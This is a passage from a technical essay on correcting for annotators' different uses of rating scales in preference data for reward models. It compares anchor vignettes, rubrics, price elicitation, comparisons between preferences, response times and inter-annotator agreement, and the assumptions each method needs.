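Suppose Ida and Jon each rate two anchor responses and then two new ones. Ida places the anchors 20 points apart and the new responses 10 points apart. Jon's gaps are 60 and 30. The obvious correction divides each person's ratings by that person's anchor gap:

Ida: 10/20 = ½ anchor unit

Jon: 30/60 = ½ anchor unit

Ida and Jon now appear to care equally about the new pair. As before, more than one explanation fits their ratings.

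| Explanation | Stretch (Ida, Jon) | True strength on the anchors | True strength on the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon spreads his scores more widely | 5, 15 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Jon cares more about both pairs | 5, 5 | 4, 12 | 2, 6 |

If the first explanation is true, the correction is right. If the second is true, Jon cares three times as much as Ida, and the correction erases the difference. In symbols, if a person's stretch is b and the true strengths of preference are D on the anchors and d on the new pair, the corrected gap is

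(b × d) / (b × D) = d / D

The stretch cancels, but the result still depends on how the person feels about the anchors. Anchors are still better than standardising because a developer can choose a pair that people probably feel similarly about, but has no control over how much each person's utilities vary.

A badly chosen anchor pair can also create false differences between annotators. Suppose the anchors differ in tone and the new pair in accuracy. Ida and Jon have the same stretch and care equally about accuracy, but Jon cares three times as much about tone. Ida's gaps are again 20 on the anchors and 10 on the new pair, while Jon's are 60 and 10. After the correction, Ida's preference for accuracy is half an anchor unit and Jon's is a sixth, so Jon loses influence over accuracy because he cares more about tone.

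The result is even worse if people disagree about which anchor is better. If the blunt and careful answers about lending money to a brother served as the lower and higher anchors, Ana's anchor gap would be negative, and dividing by it would reverse all her preferences.

### Anchors for graded comparisons

Anchors can also supply the missing multiplier for graded comparisons, even though these provide no scores to divide. The labels for the two cover letters didn't show whether Ben has the same noise as Ana and a third of her threshold, or the same threshold and three times her noise. Suppose both also judge a set of anchor pairs. In each pair, one response is better by 2 for both of them, on the scale where Ana's noise is 1 and her threshold is 3.

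| | Picks the better anchor | Calls it "significantly better" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 88% | 27% |
| Ben, if his noise equals Ana's | 88% | 73% |
| Ben, if his threshold equals Ana's | 66% | 42% |

The two accounts now predict different labels, and about thirty anchor judgements would usually be enough to tell them apart. This requires both of King and colleagues' assumptions to hold. The anchor difference must be 2 for both people, and each person must use the labels in the same way, and with the same amount of noise, on anchors as on ordinary pairs.

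The responses in each anchor pair also need to differ by the right amount. If one response is obviously better, everyone always marks it "significantly better", which shows only that everyone's threshold is lower than the difference. Estimating a threshold takes some pairs just below it and some just above it, and those pairs will be different for Ana and Ben. A single reference item, or a set of glaring errors like those developers use to catch careless annotators, isn't enough to estimate both thresholds.

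### Facts and values

The assumption that everyone sees the anchors alike is easiest to defend for factual qualities. If two answers differ only in the date they give for a treaty, annotators with a reference book can agree which is correct, and they could probably agree on how accurate each answer is overall. Such pairs make good anchors when the task is to rate accuracy. Pairs that differ in how completely they answer a question or how closely they follow a word limit also make good anchors.

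But annotators for preference datasets usually judge which response is better overall. A history teacher may care much more about a wrong date than someone who only wanted the gist, so their ratings of the same pair reflect how much each values accuracy as well as how each uses the scale. Correcting for scale use requires annotators to agree on how much better one anchor is than the other, and agreeing on the facts only settles which one is better.

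When a quality is contested, annotators may disagree even about which of two responses has more of it. They would not all agree on how tactful or fair any response to a question about abortion, religion or a family quarrel is. Using the majority's view as the anchor's true value would treat the minority's disagreement as misuse of the scale.

One alternative is closer to the original vignettes, in which people judged somebody else's situation. A developer could describe a user and what happened to her, then ask annotators how much better one response was for her than another. For example, Lena asks for a cover letter. She would have to change one word of response A before sending it, but rewrite response B completely. Annotators with opposite tastes in cover letters could agree on how much trouble B caused her. The anchor would then depend less on their own preferences, although they would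 still have to imagine how much Lena minds.

### Rubrics, examples and training

Clearer instructions aim to prevent differences in scale use rather than correct for them later. The simplest approach is to label the ends of the scale with words, which King and colleagues say "undoubtedly helps, but is often insufficient". An older technique asks respondents to name the most extreme examples they know and place themselves between them. King and colleagues are more critical of this technique because it often makes answers less reliable and fails if people know different extremes.

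Giving everyone the same best and worst references solves that particular problem. It also amounts to using King and colleagues' formula with the references as the two vignettes, so it requires the difference in value between the references to be the same for everyone, as in Boutilier's condition.

Rubrics such as NVIDIA's go further by tying each label to a kind of flaw. Annotators who follow one could have almost identical thresholds, especially if they train with worked examples. But the labels would then reflect the rubric writer's view of how serious each flaw is, and an annotator who feels unusually strongly about a flaw couldn't report that. That limitation is acceptable for errors in a medical answer. In the loan question, both answers are sound, so either the rubric writer would have to decide how much bluntness matters or annotators would fall back on their own thresholds.

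Rubrics and training don't guarantee agreement, even on fairly objective tasks. Son and colleagues' Korean annotators had both and still often disagreed in their ratings. Agreement on the training examples isn't enough to show that training worked, because annotators may have just learned those answers. A better test would use new pairs with different flaws, right after training and again several weeks later.

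### Rescaling from written explanations

If two annotators choose different labels but write the same criticism, they may be using the scale differently. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tried using annotators' explanations to convert their labels to scores. Eight crowdworkers judged whether answers to questions about an article were complete or were missing minor, major or all information, and explained each judgement. The researchers then gave GPT-4 the article, the label, the explanation and a rubric, and asked it for a score from 0 to 100.

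Three experts scored 145 of the judgements with the same rubric. The table shows how far each method's scores were from the experts' average, in points out of 100.

| Method | "Missing minor" | "Missing major" | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scores of 100, 70, 30 and 0 | 15.1 | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4 without the rubric | 15.6 | 19.8 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4 with the rubric | 7.9 | 14.4 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4's average score for each label, with the rubric | 8.7 | 14.1 | 8.4 |

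GPT-4 with the rubric came closest to the experts overall, but the annotators' individual explanations contributed little. The method in the last row ignores them and gives every judgement with the same label the same score, yet its error is only 0.3 points higher. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding a better score for "missing minor". For "missing major", GPT-4 did slightly worse than the fixed score of 30.

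The method didn't bring the annotators into closer agreement either. The average rank correlation between two annotators was 0.33 before rescaling and 0.32 after. Wadhwa and colleagues present this as a success, because they wanted to preserve real disagreement while making finer distinctions. The rubric also limited how far GPT-4 could correct a label. It deducts 5 to 30 points for missing minor details and at least 40 for missing a major one, and GPT-4 was given the annotator's label. If two annotators describe the same omission but one calls it minor and the other major, scores that follow both the labels and the rubric will differ by at least ten points.

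The experts who were supposed to provide the standard also had trouble applying the rubric consistently, and they used the scale differently from one another. Their scores typically differed by 4 to 6 points on "missing minor" judgements but by 13 to 22 points on "missing major" ones, and one expert spread the "missing major" scores more widely than the other two.

Developers could try this on HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3, whose annotators explained their choices in writing. It seems most promising for complaints about missing or incorrect information, since Wadhwa and colleagues assume that each question has a right answer annotators can identify. An annotator who writes "too preachy" has named the fault but hasn't said how much it matters to them. A language model might infer the strength of the preference from the wording, but some people write more emphatically than others, just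 as some choose stronger labels.

### A design for preference datasets

To anchor graded comparisons, a developer could start with about forty pairs, half with factual flaws and half with described users. Each half should include differences of several sizes.

| Size of difference | Factual flaw in one response | Consequence for the described user |
|---|---|---|
| Small | A misspelt name | Lena changes one word before sending her letter |
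| Medium | The wrong railway platform | Lena rewrites half the letter |
| Large | Ten times the correct dose of a medicine | Lena misses the application deadline |

Annotators would judge these anchor pairs with the same labels and on the same screen as their ordinary work. The developer would randomise which response comes first, spread the anchors throughout the project, and use several versions of each so that people don't recognise them. If someone's labels on equivalent anchors change between the first month and the last, their thresholds have probably moved.

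A pilot should include more anchors than the final set needs. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* (King and Wand, 2007) presents methods for evaluating and choosing vignettes, and the test from *Slipping Anchor?* is also useful. The developer would drop pairs on which annotators disagree about the better response, and pairs whose apparent difference in quality varies between languages, contractors or other groups. These checks wouldn't prove that everyone perceives the remaining anchors alike, because they wouldn't detect a group that feels more strongly about everything.

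Next, the developer would estimate each annotator's noise and thresholds from the factual anchors, pulling uncertain estimates towards the group average. The developer would then use these estimates to predict the labels on the described-user anchors. If Ben's threshold for "significantly better" is low on both sets of anchors, he probably tends to use strong labels in general. If it is low only on factual flaws, he may care more about accuracy, and the developer shouldn't apply the correction to questions of tone.

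Some doubt will remain, so it makes sense to train the reward model with and without the correction and list the prompts where the preferred response changes. If annotators want different things on one of these prompts, the outcome depends on the assumptions behind the anchors.

Forty anchors would make up more than a fifth of the 184 labels that an average MultiPref annotator gave, but only 2% of the labels from someone who gives 2,000. The developer would also have to record who gave each label.

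Asking annotators to judge the anchors for a described user avoids the problem of their having different stakes, but it works only if they all imagine the same strength of feeling. If Ben's feelings, noise and thresholds are all three times Ana's, and they each assume that Lena feels as strongly as they do, his labels on the Lena pairs will match Ana's and the anchors won't correct his scale.

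## Can money, response time or comparisons between preferences supply the scale instead?

If Ben's own scale shapes how he imagines Lena's feelings, anchors can't correct for that scale. A measure of preference strength that doesn't rely on the labels might work better. Researchers have asked people how much they would pay for the better response, timed their decisions, and asked which of two preferences is stronger. We can learn a good deal about one person's preferences from these measures, but each requires a further assumption to compare Ana's preferences with Ben's.

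### Why choices can't settle trade-offs

The case for money starts with a proof in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) that no algorithm can always select a developer's preferred language model from choices between responses alone. The proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts. Say that model M gives the better answer to a medical question and model N writes the better poem. A developer who cares more about medicine prefers M overall, and one who cares more about poetry prefers N. But both would choose M's medical answer and N's poem, so an algorithm that sees only those choices must give both developers the same model, and one developer gets the model they like less.

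The proof leaves out noise, but even when choices are noisy, how often people choose one response over another need not show how strongly they prefer it. Whitfill and Slocum give an example. Almost everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with one, and almost everyone would choose sound medical advice over dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives both improvements about the same reward gap, although the second matters far more.

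Whitfill and Slocum are concerned only with the developer's preference, although the two preferences in the proof could be Ana's and Ben's. They state in a footnote that they are not trying to combine preferences across people, so they only need a measure of strength that compares one improvement with another on the same person's scale.

### A price for each improvement

Their annotators saw a prompt with two responses, put the better one on top, and typed in the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. At any higher price, they would rather keep the money. Nobody actually paid, and Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which real and hypothetical payments did not differ greatly. If w is the price an annotator puts on getting A instead of B, the training loss is

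loss = (r_A − r_B − w)²

The best-fitting reward gap for a pair is the average price people would pay, with prices for B counted as negative. Suppose six people would pay $1 each for A and four would pay $3 each for B. The gap is (6 − 12)/10, or −0.60, so B gets the higher reward. A margin cannot make one label count more than twice as much as another, but prices have no such limit, so one person who would pay $100 for A outweighs 99 who would pay $1 each for B.

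Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data, this method always selects the preferred model. The proof assumes that a person's fifth dollar is worth as much to them as the first, which is reasonable for small sums.

The released dataset, CardinalPrefs, combines prices with values from another version of the task, in which annotators treated a reference improvement as worth 1 and valued the others relative to it. The unit in that version is the reference improvement instead of a dollar. Five annotators, some undergraduates and some experienced freelancers, judged more than 25,000 pairs. Naming a price took them roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing. Only one annotator judged each pair in the training data. On a small separate set, the annotators' judgements matched about 67% of the time, and they earned bonuses for matching.

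The values look sensible in Whitfill and Slocum's examples. One annotator valued a full answer about data structures over a spreadsheet error message at 6.34, and a more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family" received 0.13.

Whitfill and Slocum checked that the prices carry information by training one model on prices and another on choices alone, using DPO, and comparing both models' reward gaps with new prices. The squared error was 55.92% lower for the model trained on prices. This comparison favours that model, because squared error depends on the size of the gaps as well as their order, and the other model's training data didn't include their size. A correlation would have been a fairer test.

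They also argue that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong because the distribution of prices is more sharply peaked than a logistic curve. But the model assumes a logistic distribution only for the noise in repeated judgements of one pair. It doesn't restrict how strengths vary across pairs.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which annotators priced the differences between two models' responses on three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. In 401 trials, training on prices favoured a model the annotator liked at least as much as the other 90.3% of the time, against 83.3% for training on choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 trials. Prices were right in 44 of these and choices in 16, counting both as right when the annotator liked the models equally. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several set-ups and expanded the one that looked promising, which may exaggerate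 the difference. Still, the result suggests that people's prices reflect the trade-offs they would make.

Training a full chatbot on CardinalPrefs gave more mixed results. The table shows percentages.

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
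| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8 | 5.9 |

The model trained on prices did better on substance and worse on style, which is the kind of trade-off Whitfill and Slocum wanted. Its improvement on Arena-Hard was 55% in relative terms but only 2.1 points, and they report no margin of error. In a separate simulation, where a reward model both supplied the preference strengths and scored the results, training on strengths raised the average reward by 50%. That simulation had only one scale, so it couldn't test how prices from different people combine.

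### What a dollar is worth

Bluntness is a matter of style, and on the loan question Ana and Ben would pay for opposite answers. A person's price depends on the strength of their preference and on how much they value a dollar:

price = strength of preference / value of one dollar

Suppose Ben cares more than Ana but is poorer, so that each dollar matters more to him.

| | Prefers | Strength | Value of one dollar | Price |
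|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Blunt answer | 2 | 0.5 | $4 |
| Ben | Careful answer | 3 | 1.5 | $2 |

The blunt answer wins by $2, although Ben's preference is stronger. Pooling raw prices would give richer annotators more influence than poorer ones whose preferences are just as strong.

Whitfill and Slocum describe money as a natural way to calibrate annotators against one another, but their calibration comes from dividing each annotator's prices by that person's standard deviation. This removes differences in what a dollar is worth to each person, including the advantage of wealth, just as standardising ratings removes a person's stretch. It also makes the unit irrelevant, since annotators could have answered in yen or points and ended up with the same numbers. As with ratings, the result is a common scale only if everyone's preferences vary by the same amount over the pairs they judged.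 If Ana's prices have a standard deviation of $4 and Ben's have one of $2, both prices in the table become 1, and the dispute is a tie.

Whitfill and Slocum justify the division with a theorem that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant doesn't change the preferences it represents. However, the theorem applies only when the same constant multiplies the whole function. The division uses a different constant for each annotator, which changes how much the prompts they judged count relative to one another. Suppose one annotator prices medical corrections at around $10 and another prices small edits to poems at around $1, and the first annotator's prices are also ten times as spread out. After the division, an edit to a poem counts as much as a medical correction, so the prices no longer show which improvement matters more.

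The division makes sense if all annotators stand in for one developer and judge similar mixtures of prompts, because differences in spread would then come mostly from wealth or scale use. That fits the problem Whitfill and Slocum address, but the division can't show whether Ana or Ben cares more.

A developer could instead keep using dollars and adjust for income. If the benefit of money rises with the logarithm of income, equally for everyone, a dollar's value is inversely proportional to income. Suppose Ana earns $120,000 and Ben earns $40,000. As a share of income, Ben's $2 is 1.5 times Ana's $4, which matches the true ratio of 3 to 2. But this assumes that a dollar benefits everyone on the same income equally. Someone with large debts may value it far more than a colleague on the same salary, and the developer couldn't tell from the prices whether that explained a low bid.

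Whitfill and Slocum suggest that future studies could give annotators a fixed budget to spread over many improvements. A fixed budget would stop rich annotators from outbidding poor ones. It would also give the same total influence to an annotator who cares deeply about most prompts and one who hardly cares about any.

### Which preference is stronger?

Another approach needs neither money nor words such as "significantly better". A developer could remind Ana that she preferred the blunt answer about the loan and draft A of the cover letter, and ask which preference is stronger. If the strengths are d₁ for the loan and d₂ for the letter, and her judgement has logistic noise of size s, then

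P(Ana says the loan preference is stronger) = σ((d₁ − d₂) / s)

The formula doesn't include the annotator's thresholds, so the result doesn't depend on how readily she calls a preference "significant" or whether her standard for the word has changed over time.

*An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences* (Suppes and Winet, 1955) works out what can be established when one person ranks options and also judges which differences between them are larger. The paper describes an experiment in which a housewife receives a toaster and a floor waxer and may swap either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. She would presumably choose the swap that improves her situation more.

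Prices can supply the same kind of judgement. If someone would pay more for one replacement than for another, Suppes and Winet infer that the first is the larger improvement. This assumes only that people will pay more for larger improvements. A developer who doubts that $5 is worth five times $1 could therefore keep the order of each person's prices and ignore the amounts.

Judgements about order can produce numbers because differences add up. Suppose Ana thinks the improvement from response W to response M is as large as the improvement from M to response A. If W has a utility of 0 and A has a utility of 1, M must be halfway between them, at 0.5. A response halfway between W and M has a utility of 0.25, and she can keep dividing the scale this way. The axioms guarantee that such midpoints exist and that no difference is infinitely larger than another.

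Under these axioms, Suppes and Winet prove that a utility function u exists such that

|u(x) − u(y)| ≤ |u(z) − u(w)|

exactly when the person judges the difference between x and y to be no larger than the difference between z and w. They also prove that if two functions u₁ and u₂ both fit the judgements, then

u₁ = αu₂ + β, with α > 0

The constant β sets the zero and α sets the unit. Ana's answers determine everything else, so they can show that she cares exactly twice as much about the loan as about the letter. This is a much better scale than a few labels provide, but her answers still don't determine α. Tripling all of Ana's utilities triples both sides of every inequality and changes none of her answers.

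To fix Ben's unit relative to Ana's, someone would have to compare a difference Ana feels with one Ben feels. Neither of them feels both. A third person could guess from what they know of the two, but the guess would depend on that person's own idea of how much each difference matters.

### Training on comparisons between preferences

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, turned these comparisons into a training method. For each pair of preferences, the loss is

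loss = −log σ(gap of the stronger preference − gap of the weaker preference)

If the model's reward gap is 1.1 for the stronger preference and 0.8 for the weaker one, the loss is 0.55. Widening the stronger gap to 3.0 lowers the loss to 0.11. Training could also lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference, so Chittepu and colleagues hold the weaker gap fixed during each update. The weaker gap then works as a margin that comes from the model's own scores instead of a developer's table. They built the method into DPO and capped the margins because training was unstable without a cap.

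Stronger preferences have more influence on the model because each comparison trains it only on the stronger of two preferences. If the developer pairs preferences at random, one that is stronger than 90% of the others gets nine times as many training examples as one that is stronger than only 10%. Chittepu and colleagues liken this to multiplying the loss by preference strength, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer2-Preference.

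The tests used UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses that language models had scored. In one set of experiments, the preference with the larger score difference counted as stronger. In another, GPT-4.1 judged which was stronger in random pairs of preferences drawn from a sample of 5,000. The win rates below are against ordinary DPO, as judged by a larger reward model.

| Method | RewardBench, score-based labels | Win rate, score-based labels | RewardBench, GPT-4.1 labels | Win rate, GPT-4.1 labels |
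|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 75.5 | – | 73.1 | – |
| Score difference as margin | 77.5 | 61.3 | 73.8 | 56.9 |
| Loss multiplied by score difference | 77.1 | 53.7 | 73.5 | 50.7 |
| Preferences over preferences | 78.9 | 62.4 | 73.6 | 62.2 |

In the second set of experiments, only the comparisons between preferences came from GPT-4.1, and the two methods in the middle rows still used UltraFeedback's scores. Excluding ties, GPT-4.1's comparisons agreed with the order of the scores 75.4% of the time. They improved the responses the model wrote but hardly changed its ability to rank other models' responses.

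Some gains in accuracy may not come from information about preference strength. Chittepu and colleagues tested a variant that compared each preference with two weaker ones, and accuracy on new UltraFeedback pairs rose from about 71% to 80%. Accuracy rose slightly further when they replaced the comparison labels with uninformative ones. They suspect that most of the improvement came from the way they sampled the pairs, which gave weak preferences more representation.

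No human answered any of these questions, and all the GPT-4.1 labels came from a single judge. A developer could give one judge a preference of Ana's and a preference of Ben's and ask which is stronger. The answers would form one scale, but it would reflect the judge's opinion of how strong each preference is. A judge who thinks tone is trivial would rank Ben's dislike of blunt answers near the bottom, however strongly Ben feels. If annotators compare only their own preferences, the answers don't show how one annotator's scale relates to another's.

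### A warning from MACBETH

Chittepu and colleagues trace their idea to MACBETH, a method that Bana e Costa and Vansnick developed in the 1990s to help people make decisions with several goals. A user compares two options at a time and says in words how much more attractive one is than the other. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, then finds numbers that fit the answers or shows that none do. For example, no numbers fit if someone calls A's advantage over B "strong" and B's advantage over C "moderate", but A's advantage over C only "weak".

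MACBETH users never judge which of two preferences is stronger. Bana e Costa and Vansnick wanted to spare people the very difficult questions in older methods, including comparisons between two pairs of options. MACBETH's six categories of difference are closer to HelpSteer's labels than to the question Chittepu's group proposes. That question could be hard for human annotators, who would have to keep two prompts and four responses in mind. Whether their answers would be reliable enough to justify the extra work is still unknown.

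MACBETH's consistency check would be useful for preference data if annotators graded several responses to the same prompt. It could reveal careless answers or thresholds that shift between comparisons. It wouldn't reveal that Ben's thresholds differ from Ana's, because each person's answers can be consistent on their own scale. *On the mathematical foundations of MACBETH* (Bana e Costa, de Corte and Vansnick, 2004) describes the method as an aid for an individual or a group. A committee that settles every judgement together would negotiate a single scale, but thousands of annotators working separately would not.

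### Ranking strengths within each annotator

*ResponseRank* obtains comparisons between preferences without asking annotators for them. It ranks each annotator's choices using a signal of preference strength, such as the strength label. But all the rankings train one shared reward model, so the loss still determines how disagreements between annotators are resolved.

Suppose Ana marks her loan preference "clear" and her cover-letter preference "slight". If the reward gaps in favour of her choices are g₁ for the loan and g₂ for the letter, the method maximises

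[e^g₁ / (e^g₁ + e^g₂ + 1)] × [e^g₂ / (e^g₂ + 1)]

The 1 in each denominator comes from the imaginary comparison with a gap of zero. When both gaps are zero, the loan choice pushes its gap up with a force of 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, and the letter choice pushes its gap up with a force of 1/2 − 1/3, or 0.17. If Ben uses the labels the other way round, "slight" for the loan and "clear" for the letter, then on the loan question Ana's choice pushes towards the blunt answer four times as hard as Ben's pushes towards the careful one.

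Ben may feel more strongly than Ana about both questions, but the method can't account for that. It gives each ranking of two choices the same total force, 0.83, and divides it according to the annotator's own order. Much like giving everyone an equal budget, this assumes equal stakes instead of measuring them.

The experiments on MultiPref used one randomly chosen judgement per pair for training and repeated each test 30 times with different data splits. The scores below are from RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark.

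| Signal used to rank preferences | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Stated strength, ranked within annotator | 53.2 |
| Agreement between the four annotators | 55.6 |
| Response time, ranked within annotator and text length | 47.2 |
| Random order | 47.7 |

Stated strength added 0.6 points, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.414). MultiPref has only two degrees of strength, and a third of the comparisons had no partner with a different label, so the method couldn't use their strength. On new MultiPref pairs, stated strength raised accuracy from 70.9% to 73.9%, but ordinary Bradley–Terry training reached 74.2% when it stopped one pass through the data earlier. These results give little reason to think that differences in scale use were hiding a large benefit from the labels.

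### Can a stopwatch measure strength?

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists often explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for one option builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a boundary and the person decides. The drift, or average speed of the build-up, is proportional to the difference in utility:

drift = sensitivity × (utility of A − utility of B)

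The distance to the boundary represents caution. If the drift is v, the distance is c and the fluctuations have size 1, then

P(picks A) = σ(2cv)

average decision time = (c / v) × tanh(cv)

Suppose Ana and Ben each pick the same response 88% of the time, but Ana takes 0.76 seconds on average and Ben takes 3.05. The formulas give Ana a drift of 1 and a distance of 1, and Ben a drift of 0.5 and a distance of 2. Ben is more cautious, and evidence builds up half as fast for him. Choices alone couldn't separate caution from drift, so response time adds information.

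Ben's lower drift doesn't show whether he or Ana cares more. His preference could be half as strong as hers, or their preferences could be equal and his sensitivity half of hers. He could even care twice as much as Ana, if his sensitivity is a quarter of hers. The calculation also assumes that the fluctuations are the same size for both people and that neither spends any time reading, which is unrealistic for long responses.

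*ResponseRank* avoids some of these problems by comparing times only within each annotator. In a simulation with annotators who worked at different speeds, and without random error, this raised accuracy from 77.7% for the Bradley–Terry model to 82.1%. Comparing times across annotators lowered accuracy to 73.3%, because fast workers appeared to have strong preferences. The simulated annotators all had the same preferences, so the experiment didn't test what happens when people who work at different speeds disagree.

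On MultiPref, response time worked no better than a random order. The recorded times covered the whole task, in which annotators also rated several qualities and justified their answers. Within a typical annotator's work, time correlated at 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement between annotators. A task in which people only choose might produce more useful times.

### Why agreement isn't intensity

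Agreement between annotators was the most useful signal, adding 3.0 points. To measure agreement on each pair, *ResponseRank* counts a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtracts the less popular response's total from the more popular one's, and divides by four.

| Labels from four annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All four slightly prefer A | 0.5 |
| Three clearly prefer A, one clearly prefers B | 0.5 |
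| Two clearly prefer A, two clearly prefer B | 0 |
| All four call it a tie | 0 |

The agreement score does not distinguish a mild consensus from a strong majority with a strong dissenter, or a bitter split from indifference. If people are divided over the loan question, agreement will be low however much they care. Agreement can indicate strength when everyone wants the same thing, because people then differ mainly on close calls, but it is least informative when they want different things.

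The dissenter in the second row may fare particularly badly. Training uses one randomly chosen judgement per pair, and if it is the dissenter's, the method records a preference for B with a strength of 0.5, a number that comes mostly from three people who prefer A. A variant that corrected the sign in such cases scored slightly lower on RewardBench 2.

Agreement also takes more work to collect. The method matched the final Bradley–Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair needed four judgements instead of one, so it took about 2.8 times as many judgements in total. The formula adds up different people's labels as though "clear" meant the same strength to all of them. Changing the value of a slight preference to 0.25 or 0.75 barely changed the results, probably because the score depends mainly on how many people take each side.

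### What each method assumes about other people

| Method | What it measures within a person | What it must assume between people |
|---|---|---|
| Raw prices | Strength relative to the value of a dollar | A dollar is worth the same to everyone |
| Prices divided by standard deviation | Strength relative to that person's typical preference | Everyone's preferences vary equally |
| Comparisons between a person's own preferences | The order of their preferences by strength and, with enough comparisons, the ratios | Everyone's unit is equal, or some other source fixes it |
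| One judge comparing everyone's preferences | The judge's view of how much each difference matters | The judge's view matches what each annotator feels |
| Labels ranked within each annotator | The order of strengths, without a shared threshold | Each ranking deserves the same total influence |
| Response time | Speed of decision, which also reflects caution and reading | Equal sensitivity, once caution and reading time are known |
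| Agreement | Nothing about one person's strength | People who disagree do so because the call is close |

A developer with a single preference to satisfy needs only the left-hand side of the table, where prices and comparisons between preferences both look promising. When annotators want different things, the choice depends on which assumption is easiest to defend or check. Raw prices have an advantage here because a developer can ask annotators about their income and debts and adjust for them, whereas no comparable information exists about the size of a person's unit of preference.

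Prices could also help to test the labels. A developer could recruit annotators with similar finances, have them price and label the same pairs, and find the price at which each person switches from "slightly better" to "significantly better". If Ana switches at $5 and Ben at $1, Ben probably uses the strong label for weaker preferences, and the developer could check his labels on the anchor pairs for the same pattern. If the two measures agreed, they would be stronger evidence together than either alone, because people who tend to use strong words don't necessarily tend to name low prices.

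The test would still miss a difference in intensity that applies equally to the responses and to what money can buy. If Ben cares three times as much as Ana about the responses but no more about money, his prices will be three times hers. But if he also cares three times as much about everything the money could buy, his prices will be the same as hers.
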